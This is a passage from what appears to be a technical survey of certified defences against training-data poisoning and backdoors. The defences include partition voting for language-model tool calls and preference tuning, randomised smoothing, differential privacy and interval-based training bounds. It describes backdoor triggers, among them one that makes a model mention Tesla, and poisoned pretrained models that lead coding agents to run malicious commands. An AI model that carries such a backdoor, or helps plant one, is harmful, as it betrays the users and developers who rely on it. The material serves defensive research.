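For a longer text, Ghitu and Wicker calculate a stability radius at each position and take the smallest. If three tokens have radii of 6, 2 and 4, no attack with two changes can alter any of them. This works because an attack has to change some token first, and until then the models are continuing the original text, so the radii calculated for that text still apply.

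The same rule is more cautious than necessary for a harmful phrase. The attacker has to win the vote at every position to produce the whole phrase, so the largest of the radii would also be a valid bound.

Voting token by token is slow because no model can start on the next token until all of them have voted on the current one. The models can instead vote on phrases, each generating several tokens before the votes are counted. This requires fewer rounds, but models whose phrases differ by one word are voting for different phrases. Voting on five-token phrases gave validity guarantees similar to those for single tokens, with about a fifth of the computation.

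Later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones because the models tended to converge on the same stock refusals. Ghitu and Wicker think the small amount of data in each shard strengthened this effect. A model can therefore be very stable without being useful, like the classifier that always answers "dog".

Validity can also cover a conversation. Suppose a poisoned model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, and the user replies, "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the model repeats the advice, so the same poisoned dataset has to make the harmful answer win both votes. Ghitu and Wicker calculate the worst case by adapting the integer program that Chen and colleagues used for a whole test set.

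### Certificates for tool calls

Language models that act as agents often choose which outside program, or tool, to call. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each shard. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

The vote chose the right tool for 67% of test requests, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown because the vote was not compared with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples.

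The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the data, just below the maximum of 250 for 500 votes. If that figure is right, then for at least half the test requests, nearly all the models voted the same way. That is a lot of agreement for models each trained on 100 examples, fewer than one per tool. Some of it probably comes from the pretrained model they share.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor takes 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. With enough processors, the models could run in parallel and answer in about 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote up to 5.9 times faster on one processor, because the models could share the earlier layers, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

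### Certificates for preference tuning

Ghitu and Wicker also fine-tuned three models on human preferences between pairs of answers, using 20 shards. The table gives the share of prompts with a certificate for the first token of the answer, because that token often determines whether a model refuses. The run-off is the two-round vote of Rezaei and colleagues.

| Model | Budget | Stability, plain vote | Stability, run-off | Validity, plain vote |
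|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

A plain vote of 20 models can certify stability against at most nine changes without relying on ties, and certifying nine requires a unanimous vote. The run-off helped much more here than on images, where it added at most about five points, possibly because the dissenting models spread their votes over many different first tokens and a run-off lets them switch to the winner.

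At a budget of nine, the run-off's stability figures are higher than the validity figures. A harmless first token that cannot change cannot become harmful, so in these cases the run-off also protects better against harmful first tokens.

The guarantees cover only short stretches of text. With one poisoned example, the plain vote certified the stability of about six tokens on average, and the run-off about eight. With nine poisoned examples, the plain vote certified less than one token. The validity guarantees covered between 20 and 25 tokens with one poisoned example, and eight or nine tokens with nine. This test used unsafe answers from the preference data as targets.

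When Ghitu and Wicker certified 100 prompts together, the reported validity for Gemma2-2B at a budget of nine rose from 26.2% to 95.5%, which looks too high. At a budget of seven, certifying each prompt separately fails on 34% of prompts, meaning an attacker could induce the harmful token by capturing seven well-chosen models. On each of those prompts, nine models picked at random would also be enough at least 78% of the time. Some fixed group of nine must therefore succeed on at least a quarter of all prompts, so a correct certificate could not exceed about 73%.

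The optimisation problem as printed contains a mistake that would produce figures like these. It stops the attacker from capturing any model that does not already vote for the harmful token, but the proof excludes only models that already vote for it.

The vote also did well against an actual backdoor attack on 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers. In the worst case for a single model, the trigger made OLMo-1B mention Tesla in an additional 48.9% of answers, compared with 5.7% for the vote. Some of this difference may come from shorter training, since each of the 20 voting models trained for 250 steps and the single model trained for 5,000.

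### Triggers in the prompt

Ghitu and Wicker state that their certificates do not solve the problem of triggered backdoors. The percentages above come from ordinary prompts, and a prompt with a trigger may have a much smaller radius. As with images, a new certificate for that prompt would rule out an effect of the poison but not of the trigger.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) includes the trigger in its guarantee for text classifiers. It splits up the words instead of the examples. A hash function assigns every word to one of several groups, and each model trains only on the words from its group, in a fixed order, together with the label of the whole text. The developer divides each test input in the same way.

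If the trigger is the nonsense word "cf", it affects only one model, however many training texts contain it. A trigger of two different words affects at most two models. If nine models vote 7 to 2 that a review is positive, any two trigger words across the training data and the test input can change at most two votes, which still leaves a 5 to 4 majority for positive.

The guarantee does not cover false labels. If the attacker has also relabelled some texts, it ensures only that the prediction is the same as it would have been with those false labels and no trigger words. In one test, an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time against earlier defences succeeded 17.54% of the time against *TextGuard*. *TextGuard* removes the word order and most of each sentence, so it is hard to see how it could work for a model that has to write text.

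### Poison in the pretrained model

The shard models in Targeted Partition Aggregation all start from the same pretrained model, which the certificates assume to be clean. If it contains a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, every shard model may respond to the trigger. A unanimous vote for the attacker's command would then receive the largest possible radius, because no small change to the fine-tuning data could alter it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of pretrained models can lead coding agents to run malicious commands.

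Extending the vote to pretraining would require many separately pretrained models. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the winner needs a lead of 501 votes, so there must be at least 501 models. The largest models in the experiment by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 501 models leaves about 519 million for each, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for only 26 million parameters.

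He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, claim a certificate against backdoors planted during pretraining, but only for text classifiers. They add random noise to the model's parameters and random edits to the input, and take a vote over many noisy versions. The vote is supposed to give the same answer as a model that was never poisoned.

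The certificate limits how many words the trigger may change, but not how far poisoning may have moved the model's parameters. Noise alone cannot guarantee the clean answer if the poisoned model can be arbitrarily different from the clean one. The proof therefore also assumes what He and colleagues call "effective parameter smoothing".

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one sequence of 1,024 tokens can affect the probability of any training outcome. The paper makes no claim about poisoning, and its guarantee is for a single sequence, whereas an attacker who plants 250 documents controls many. The model also performs only about as well as ordinary models of similar size did five years earlier. On one set of trivia questions it scored 11%, compared with 40% for a newer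 Gemma model of the same size trained without differential privacy.

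## Adding randomness to training through smoothing and differential privacy

Adding random noise to training protects the privacy of the people whose data a model learns from, and it also limits the effect of poisoning. If training is random enough, two datasets that differ in a few examples produce nearly the same distribution of models. A poisoner who changes only a few examples therefore cannot make any prediction much more or less likely, or change the expected error by much.

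Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples with two possible labels, and flips each label with a probability of 40% before training. About 400 labels end up wrong, give or take 15. If an attacker has already flipped ten labels, each of those has a 60% chance of ending up wrong instead of 40%, so the attack adds only about two wrong labels on average. A proof also has to allow for the attacker's choice of which labels to flip, but the noise still hides much of the attack. However, the model then has to learn from data in which about 40% of the labels are wrong.

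Bagging gets its randomness from sampling the data. The methods below add noise to the labels, the images or the gradients.

### Flipping labels at random

Randomised smoothing began as a defence against attacks at test time. The developer runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the class that the model predicts most often. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, moved the noise to the training labels. They flip each label with probability $q$ and take the answer that the resulting models would give most often.

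Let $p$ be the probability of that answer in a problem with two classes. If two datasets differ in $r$ labels, the KL divergence between their noisy versions, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, is $r(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. The most common answer cannot change as long as this divergence is at most $\frac12\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$. The prediction is therefore safe against $r$ flipped labels whenever

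$$r\;\le\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

With $q=0.4$ and $p=0.99$, this covers 19 flips. With $q=0.1$ and the same $p$, it covers none, because less noise hides the effect of each flip less well. But less noise also makes the models agree more, so $p$ can be much closer to 1.

A developer who estimates $p$ by training models can't take advantage of this. If 1,000 models all give the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 99.3%, which covers a single flip at $q=0.1$. Rosenfeld (2020) also calls training thousands of networks from scratch "wildly intractable" in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*.

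Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore bound $p$ by calculation. They fix a set of features in advance and fit a linear classifier to them by least squares. The classifier's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the Chernoff bound, an inequality for sums of independent random terms, gives an upper limit on the probability of the opposite answer. This takes about as long as an ordinary prediction, and the resulting certificate holds with certainty rather than with high probability.

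On Dogfish, the method certified 81.3% accuracy with up to 23 of the 1,800 training labels flipped. A simple attack with at most 23 flips could change an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, with features learned from unlabelled images, the method classified half the test images correctly and certified those answers against up to 175 flips. Levine and Feizi certified half the test images against 392 flips, more than twice as many, by splitting the labels among 1,000 models.

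The Dogfish result used a flip probability of only 0.0001, so most noisy copies of the data would contain no flips. By the formula above, certifying 23 flips requires the opposite answer to have a probability below $10^{-184}$, which no amount of sampling could establish.

This kind of classifier doesn't really need the noise, because each flipped label moves the weighted sum by a known amount. A developer could sort the labels by their effect and count how many flips it would take to change the answer. That calculation, like the proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues, assumes that the weights do not depend on the labels. In the experiments, the weights depended slightly on the labels, because the labels helped to set the strength of regularisation. Noise is more useful for deep networks, where nobody can write the prediction as a simple function of the training data.

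### Adding noise to the training images

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) used smoothing against backdoors in deep networks in *RAB*. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of every training image, trained a network on the noisy images, and repeated the process up to 1,000 times. They then combined the networks' predictions by vote.

Let $\delta_i$ be the attacker's change to training image $i$. The size of the whole attack is

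$$d=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}$$

The attack shifts the centre of the noise by $d$, which can lower the winning label's probability $p_A$. In the worst case, the noise values that produce the winning label all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attack shifts the noise straight towards that boundary. The winning label's probability then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For example, if $p_A$ is 99% and $d=\sigma$, it can fall to about 91% but no further.

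By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise from $p_B$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+d/\sigma)$. The winner stays ahead as long as

$$d\;<\;\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

If $r$ images contain the same trigger of size $s$, then $d=s\sqrt r$. On CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues used $\sigma=0.2$ and triggers of size 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.1 makes a trigger of this size. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks gives a radius of only about 0.49, enough for 24 images with such a trigger.

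The table gives their results for a one-pixel trigger. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last two columns cover only test images on which the backdoor succeeded against an ordinary network, so the certified figures cannot be compared with certified accuracy on a whole test set.

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy without RAB | Accuracy with RAB | Correct despite trigger | Correct and certified |
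|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

Training so many networks was feasible because each started from an existing network and was fine-tuned on very little data. For CIFAR-10, this was 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images. Weber and colleagues also had to add noise to the test images, because networks trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones. They used a fixed noise pattern for each network, computed from a hash of its parameters. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

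The guarantee places no limit on the trigger in the test image. Like TextGuard's guarantee, however, it does not cover false labels, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flips remain a threat.

### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Noisy images make poor training data, so *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to the training images and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. The smoothing proof still applies because processing the images after adding the noise cannot make two noisy datasets easier to tell apart. The proof requires a diffusion model that the attacker has not poisoned.

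The experiment used 10,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each taking 15 seconds to train. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

The certificate covers small changes to the pixels of existing training images, measured as a single distance across the whole dataset. It does not cover changed labels, added or deleted images, or triggers at test time. With $\sigma=1$ and all 10,000 networks in agreement, it covers a distance of up to about 3.2 at 99.9% confidence. Changing every colour value in just one CIFAR-10 photograph by 16 of the 255 brightness levels moves the dataset by 3.48, which is beyond that limit. An attack that changes 500 photographs by the same amount moves it by about 78.

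### From privacy to a bound on error

Differential privacy, which Sinha and colleagues used to pretrain VaultGemma, has an exact definition. Training is now random, so $M(D)$ is a random model. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of models,

$$\Pr[M(D')\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S]+\delta$$

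With $\varepsilon=1$, changing one training example can raise an outcome's probability to at most about 2.7 times its original value, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Developers usually set $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of training examples.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this definition into a limit on poisoning. The test error $R(\theta)$ lies between 0 and 1, so we can write its average as an integral over thresholds:

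$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(M(D'))\big]=\int_0^1\Pr\big[R(M(D'))>a\big]\,da$$

For each threshold $a$, the definition applies to the set $S$ of models with an error above $a$. Integrating both sides of the inequality over $a$ shows that, after one change to the data, the expected error is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its clean value, plus $\delta$.

An attacker who makes $k$ changes passes through $k$ steps of this kind. Each step multiplies the previous bound by $e^\varepsilon$ and adds $\delta$, which gives

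$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(M(D'))\big]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(M(D))\big]+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

This bound applies to the trained model's performance and holds for any network. The proof does not require convexity, assumptions about what the poison looks like, or a region enclosing the parameters that training could reach. Ma and colleagues derived it three years before Yang and colleagues complained that defences, including private training, guarantee nothing about performance. The bound also requires the expected error without an attack.

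Suppose that error is 5%, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible. The error is then at most 13.6% after one change and 36.9% after two. After three, the bound is 100.4%, so it guarantees nothing. Only the product $k\varepsilon$ matters here, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the same three bounds apply to 10, 20 and 30 changes. To keep the bound below 10% against 500 poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0014.

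The definition also applies to accuracy, which cannot fall below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its clean value when $\delta$ is negligible. In the example, this guarantees an accuracy of at least 4.7% after three changes, which is less than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

The bound concerns the average over training runs, but a developer usually deploys the model from one run. Differential privacy also limits how much poisoning can raise the chance that a single run produces a bad model. If 1% of training runs on clean data produce a model with an error above 10%, at most 2.7% do so after one change to the data at $\varepsilon=1$. The same limit applies to targeted attacks. If clean training misclassifies the targeted photograph in 1% of runs, one change can raise this to at most 2.7%, and four changes to at most 55%. This also holds for a photograph containing a trigger,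 if the 1% was measured with the trigger present.

### What private training costs in accuracy

The standard method is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent. At each step, the developer picks a random batch of examples, shortens each example's gradient to at most a length $C$, adds the gradients together, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The limit keeps any single example from moving the parameters far, and the noise hides the movement that remains. The developer calculates $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from $\sigma$, the batch size and the number of steps.

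The earlier example's 5% error at $\varepsilon=1$ was optimistic. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD reaches 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=1$ when training from scratch, while the same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy. With a clean error of 43.6%, the main bound no longer limits the error after a single change. The accuracy version limits it to 79.3% after one change and 92.4% after two, which is worse than random guessing.

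The same paper presents a method that reaches 82.96% at $\varepsilon=1$, but the method protects the training inputs and not their labels. A guarantee derived from it would therefore not cover attackers who change labels.

Private training is much more accurate when it starts from a network pretrained on public data. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports accuracies of about 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10 for private fine-tuning methods, compared with 97.2% without privacy. But those results are for $\varepsilon=8$, where one changed example can multiply the error by almost 3,000. Training from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset at $\varepsilon=8$ gave 32.4% accuracy with DP-SGD, and the best reported result was 39.2%.

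The fine-tuning results may also be too optimistic for other tasks. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, note that the public images used for pretraining often look like the private ones. Such similarity is less likely for medical scans. A defence against poisoning that uses public pretraining data also requires that the attacker has not tampered with that data.

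### Certifying predictions with private training

Differential privacy also gives certificates for individual predictions. If most privately trained models label a photograph "dog", a few changes to the training data can lower the probability of that label by only a limited amount. The developer has to train many models to estimate this probability, but each can use the whole training set, whereas each model in a vote over shards is trained on only part of it.

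Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $k$ loses much of this advantage because it ignores the random batches. With batches of 128 from 60,000 examples, a given poisoned example is absent from almost every step. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) tried to use this by analysing the random batches and the noise together, a combination called the sampled Gaussian mechanism. If each example enters a batch with probability $q$, the batch contains at least one of $k$ poisoned examples with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. They substituted this larger probability for $q$ in the privacy formula for one example.

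With 1,000 networks, the reported certified accuracy on FashionMNIST was 52.21% against 80 insertions or deletions, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, the largest certified radius doubled.

These figures do not hold as reported. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that the analysis behind them ignores how the attacker's influence on a training step grows with the number of poisoned examples in the batch. When two land in the same batch, their gradients add up and can push the parameters twice as far as one could. With 80 poisoned examples in 60,000, this happens about six times in each pass through the data.

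The 2026 paper gives a corrected analysis that covers every possible number of poisoned examples in a batch. It also proves that no larger radius is possible without further information about how the networks learn. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for eight epochs with $\sigma=3$.

Under the paper's approximation, $k$ insertions or deletions at these settings shift the whole training run by about $k/21$ standard deviations of the noise. Substituting this shift for $d/\sigma$ in the formula from RAB gives a radius of roughly 50 for a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks. A vote over 100 shards has about the same maximum radius.

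The same calculation improves the bound on average error. If the clean error is $e$, the bound after $k$ changes is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(e)+k/21)$. For a clean error of 5%, the error is at most about 12% after 10 changes and 24% after 20. The noise at these settings corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx0.15$ with $\delta=0.00001$, and at those values the simple group bound gives no guarantee by 20 changes.

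The paper also adds Gaussian noise to the test image, so the certificate also covers an attacker who poisons the data and then applies a trigger of limited size. Weber and colleagues had earlier used differentially private networks as the voters in RAB and found that this did not significantly improve certified accuracy.

### Attacks larger than the guarantee covers

In tests, adding randomness to training often stops attacks far outside the range its guarantee covers. Hong and colleagues compared their denoising method with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ against an attacker with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 photographs. That $\delta$ is more than a thousand times the usual size, and they consider the DP-SGD guarantee valid for only one changed example. The denoising tests used light noise ($\sigma=0.1$) and far fewer networks than a certificate needs. Each entry gives the attack's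 success rate, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | No defence | DP-SGD | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 100% (93.5%) | 7% (93.9%) | 0% (93.5%) |
| Gradient Matching, from scratch | 65% (92.3%) | 4% (76.0%) | 9% (86.5%) |
| Sleeper Agent, from scratch | 34% (92.4%) | 5% (74.8%) | 17% (86.0%) |

The attacks were designed for ordinary training, so the results have the same weakness as other tests of empirical defences. The denoising method did much worse when the attacks limited the overall size of the change to each image instead of the change to each pixel. At the same noise level, Gradient Matching still succeeded 54% of the time, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% without the defence to 66.5% with it. More noise reduced both rates to 20% or less, but accuracy fell to about 72%.

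Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two private training methods simpler than DP-SGD. One method adds noise to the loss function before training, and the other adds noise to the trained parameters. The attacks succeeded once the attacker could poison enough examples, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Ma and colleagues left open whether stronger attacks exist or the bound is too pessimistic.

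## Computing every model that training could reach

In 2024, Sosnin and colleagues introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which analyses a single model trained in the ordinary way, without the noise that smoothing and differential privacy add or the vote that partition ensembles use. At each step of gradient descent, the developer updates the parameters as usual and also calculates a lower and an upper limit for each one, which enclose every value that an attacker could have caused so far. At the end of training, the limits form a box $\Theta$, and the developer bounds the error over the whole box.

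### Two steps with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and predicts $\theta$ for every input. The labels of its four training examples average 2, and the attacker may change one label by up to 1, so the average label $m$ can be anywhere from 1.75 to 2.25. With the loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$ for an example with label $y$, the average gradient is $\theta-m$. Training starts at $\theta=0$ and uses all four examples at each step, with a learning rate of 0.5.

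In the first step, the gradient lies between $-2.25$ and $-1.75$. Subtracting half of it from 0 puts $\theta$ between 0.875 and 1.125. Without an attack, $\theta$ would be 1.

In the second step, both $\theta$ and $m$ are uncertain. The lowest possible gradient is $0.875-2.25=-1.375$, and the highest is $1.125-1.75=-0.625$. The new limits are

$$0.875+0.5\times0.625=1.1875\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.125+0.5\times1.375=1.8125$$

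If training stops here, the model's squared error on a new example with label 2 is at most $(2-1.1875)^2\approx0.66$, compared with 0.25 without an attack. This bound follows from the theorem in the first section, that the worst error over all permitted datasets is at most the worst error over the box.

The true worst-case error is lower, at 0.47, which an attacker causes by reducing $m$ to 1.75 so that training ends at $\theta=1.3125$. No attack can reach the calculated limit of $\theta=1.1875$. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $\theta$ as unrelated numbers, so it uses $\theta=0.875$ before the update but $\theta=1.125$ inside the gradient.

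### From one parameter to a network

For a neural network, the developer carries intervals through every addition, multiplication and activation, first forwards to the output and then backwards to the gradients. This gives lower and upper limits on each training example's gradient for each parameter. The developer then combines these limits across the batch, using a method that depends on what the attacker can do.

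If the attacker may delete up to $k$ of the $b$ examples in a batch, the upper limit on the average gradient is the average of the $b-k$ largest upper limits. If the attacker may make small changes to $k$ examples, the developer calculates how much the worst permitted change could raise each example's upper limit, then adds the $k$ largest increases to the total.

Arbitrary replacement is harder, because a new example could have an enormous gradient. The developer therefore has to clip every component of every example's gradient to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. If $u_i$ is the upper limit for example $i$ after clipping, the average is at most

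$$\frac1b\Big(\text{sum of the } b-k \text{ largest } u_i \;+\; k\kappa\Big)$$

So the method does require a change to training for this type of attack, unless the developer was already clipping gradients in this way.

The version that needs the least computation takes about four times as many operations as an ordinary forward and backward pass, but Sosnin and colleagues found that in practice it usually less than doubled the training time.

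### Why the box grows

Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the limits on a parameter can only move apart as training continues. In the example, the width grows from 0.25 after one step to 0.625 after two and would reach about 28 after ten, although the range an attacker could achieve never exceeds 0.5.

In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) analysed this problem for another interval method. They showed that the usual proof of convergence for gradient descent fails once the box overlaps the set of best parameters, even when the loss is convex. They concluded that certified training works best with few steps and a small learning rate.

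The problem gets worse in deeper networks. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 1 gives an output in the same range. After ten such layers, the output lies between about 0.35 and 2.59. Wider output ranges lead to wider gradient ranges, which widen the weight ranges again at the next training step.

A larger budget widens the box, and the calculation also gives the attacker more freedom than the budget allows. It lets the attacker change $k$ examples in every batch, because all $k$ changes might fall in any one batch, but the certificate covers only $k$ changes in the whole dataset. It also picks the worst $k$ examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

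For these reasons, useful guarantees often require larger batches and fewer passes through the data than developers normally use. The guarantees also depend on the type of change. In a small two-class test, Sosnin and colleagues found that five flipped labels widened the bounds about as much as slight changes to 50 inputs.

### What the boxes have certified

The table summarises the larger experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues presented in 2024 and again in their 2025 paper. The electricity task is to predict a household's power consumption from about two million records. The retinal task is to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, and the driving task is to predict a steering angle from a camera image.

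| Task | Part trained under possible attack | Batch size | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | 10,000 | 1 | Informative error bound even if the attacker can slightly change all 10,000 examples in a batch |
| MNIST digits | Linear classifier on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 | Weaker certificates against label flips than a vote of 3,000 models |
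| Retinal scans | Dense layer of a small pretrained network | 6,000 | 2 | Certified accuracy falls to the pretrained model's level at about 500 slightly altered images or 600 flipped labels per batch |
| Driving | Dense layers of a pretrained network | 10,000 | 2 | Error bound worsens as the attacker changes more labels or changes them further |

None of these experiments trained a deep image network from scratch. In the retinal and driving tasks, the earlier layers were pretrained on data that the certificates assume is clean. The runs were also extremely short. Training on MNIST made three passes with all 60,000 examples in one batch, so it took three gradient steps.

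In the retinal experiment, the developer fine-tuned the pretrained model to handle scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina that the model had never seen. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on these scans from about 50% to over 80%. But once an attacker could flip 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans in it, the certificate no longer guaranteed that the fine-tuned model was better than the original. Triggers were harder to certify against. Even with no poison, allowing a change of 0.009 to each pixel at test time reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

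The method's main advantage over voting is speed. On MNIST it took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours to train the 3,000 models used for voting. But voting had higher certified accuracy at every budget in the comparison, partly because intervals give loose bounds for the loss function that developers normally use with more than two classes.

### Tightening each step

Lorenz and colleagues designed *FullCert* for an attacker who can slightly alter every training input and the test input. Training from scratch, they certified 75% accuracy on Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, against changes of up to 0.001. On telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they certified 60% against changes of up to 0.0001. Guessing would give 50% on both tasks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so an attacker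 editing such files could not make a change as small as 0.0001.

The same researchers then replaced interval arithmetic with exact optimisation within each step. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) write the forward pass, the gradients and the parameter update as constraints in one optimisation problem. They solve it twice for each parameter, once for the lowest possible new value and once for the highest. These bounds form a box that the next step starts from.

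In the example with one parameter, this removes all the slack. The second update, $\theta-0.5(\theta-m)$, simplifies to $0.5\theta+0.5m$, in which $\theta$ appears only once. The limits become 1.3125 and 1.6875, which is exactly the range an attacker can reach. The width stays below 0.5 however long training continues, because each step halves the old uncertainty before adding new uncertainty.

On Two-Moons, the improvement appeared only with larger changes to the training data. The two interval methods and *MIBP-Cert* all certified between 82% and 84% accuracy against changes of up to 0.001. Against changes of up to 0.01, Abstract Gradient Training certified 69.0%, *FullCert* 71.5% and *MIBP-Cert* 81.4%. On a breast cancer dataset with the same limit of 0.01, *MIBP-Cert* certified 51%, compared with 38% for *FullCert*.

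Exact constraints can also describe errors that no attacker caused. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom may have described their mental health too favourably. They assumed that any answer above the lowest rating could be one level too high. For 91.5% of test cases, they proved that such errors in the training data could not change the model's prediction. The model was right only about 56% of the time to begin with, so many of the predictions covered by this guarantee were wrong.

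Computing every model that training could reach requires a search that can grow exponentially. In one setting, the solver explored 36 branches for the first two training steps with 10 examples in a batch, and 174,552 with 100.

### Looking at several steps together

After each update, *MIBP-Cert* still keeps only the limits on each parameter. It discards information about which combinations of values can occur together and which examples the attacker has already changed. Sosnin and colleagues measured how much this matters by solving several steps as one problem.

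The classifier had 10 parameters and was trained for 14 steps on 128 two-dimensional points. The attacker could flip one label. The table gives the sum of the widths of the 10 parameter intervals. The linear relaxation replaces the difficult constraints with looser ones that a computer can solve faster.

| Method | Steps solved together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
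| Linear relaxation | 14 | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact constraints | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact constraints | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact constraints | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each training step exactly but separately, as *MIBP-Cert* does, removed less than half the width of the interval method's bounds. Solving all 14 steps together removed over 95% of it and was faster than solving five at a time, probably because each new group of steps had to start from an already wide box.

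Sosnin and colleagues also retrained the model with each of the 128 possible label flips. Every limit from the 14-step calculation matched the result of some flip, so no smaller box would have been valid. Some predictions that no flip could change still lacked a certificate, because the box includes combinations of parameter values that no single flip produces. When only one label can be flipped, retraining 128 times is a simpler way to find the worst case.

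### Exact answers for very small models

A certification method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it can also prove every true guarantee. Methods based on boxes are sound but incomplete, so a missing certificate may mean only that the calculation was too loose.

The exact method from the first section, published by Sosnin and colleagues in February 2026, is sound and complete for one fixed training procedure. It avoids the final box by including the test predictions in its mixed-integer program. Yes-or-no variables represent which examples the attacker changes, and continuous variables represent the parameters.

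Every poisoned dataset the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst case. The solver calculates an upper bound by relaxing the constraints, then tightens that bound by splitting the problem into cases. When the two bounds meet, the solver has found the worst attack and proved that no attack is worse. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

Sosnin and colleagues added a search to find strong attacks quickly. It swaps a few of the attacker's choices and retrains many models at once on a graphics processor. When the attacker can make only a few changes, the search can try every possible attack. For example, four label flips among 100 examples allow about four million datasets.

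Besides the 100-point test described earlier, where the solver proved the optimum only for fewer than six label flips, they ran two other experiments with linear models:

- On the Iris flower dataset, with 80 training points, the attacker could replace eight of them with arbitrary data. Tighter constraints improved the upper bound, and the added search greatly reduced the time needed to prove the optimum.
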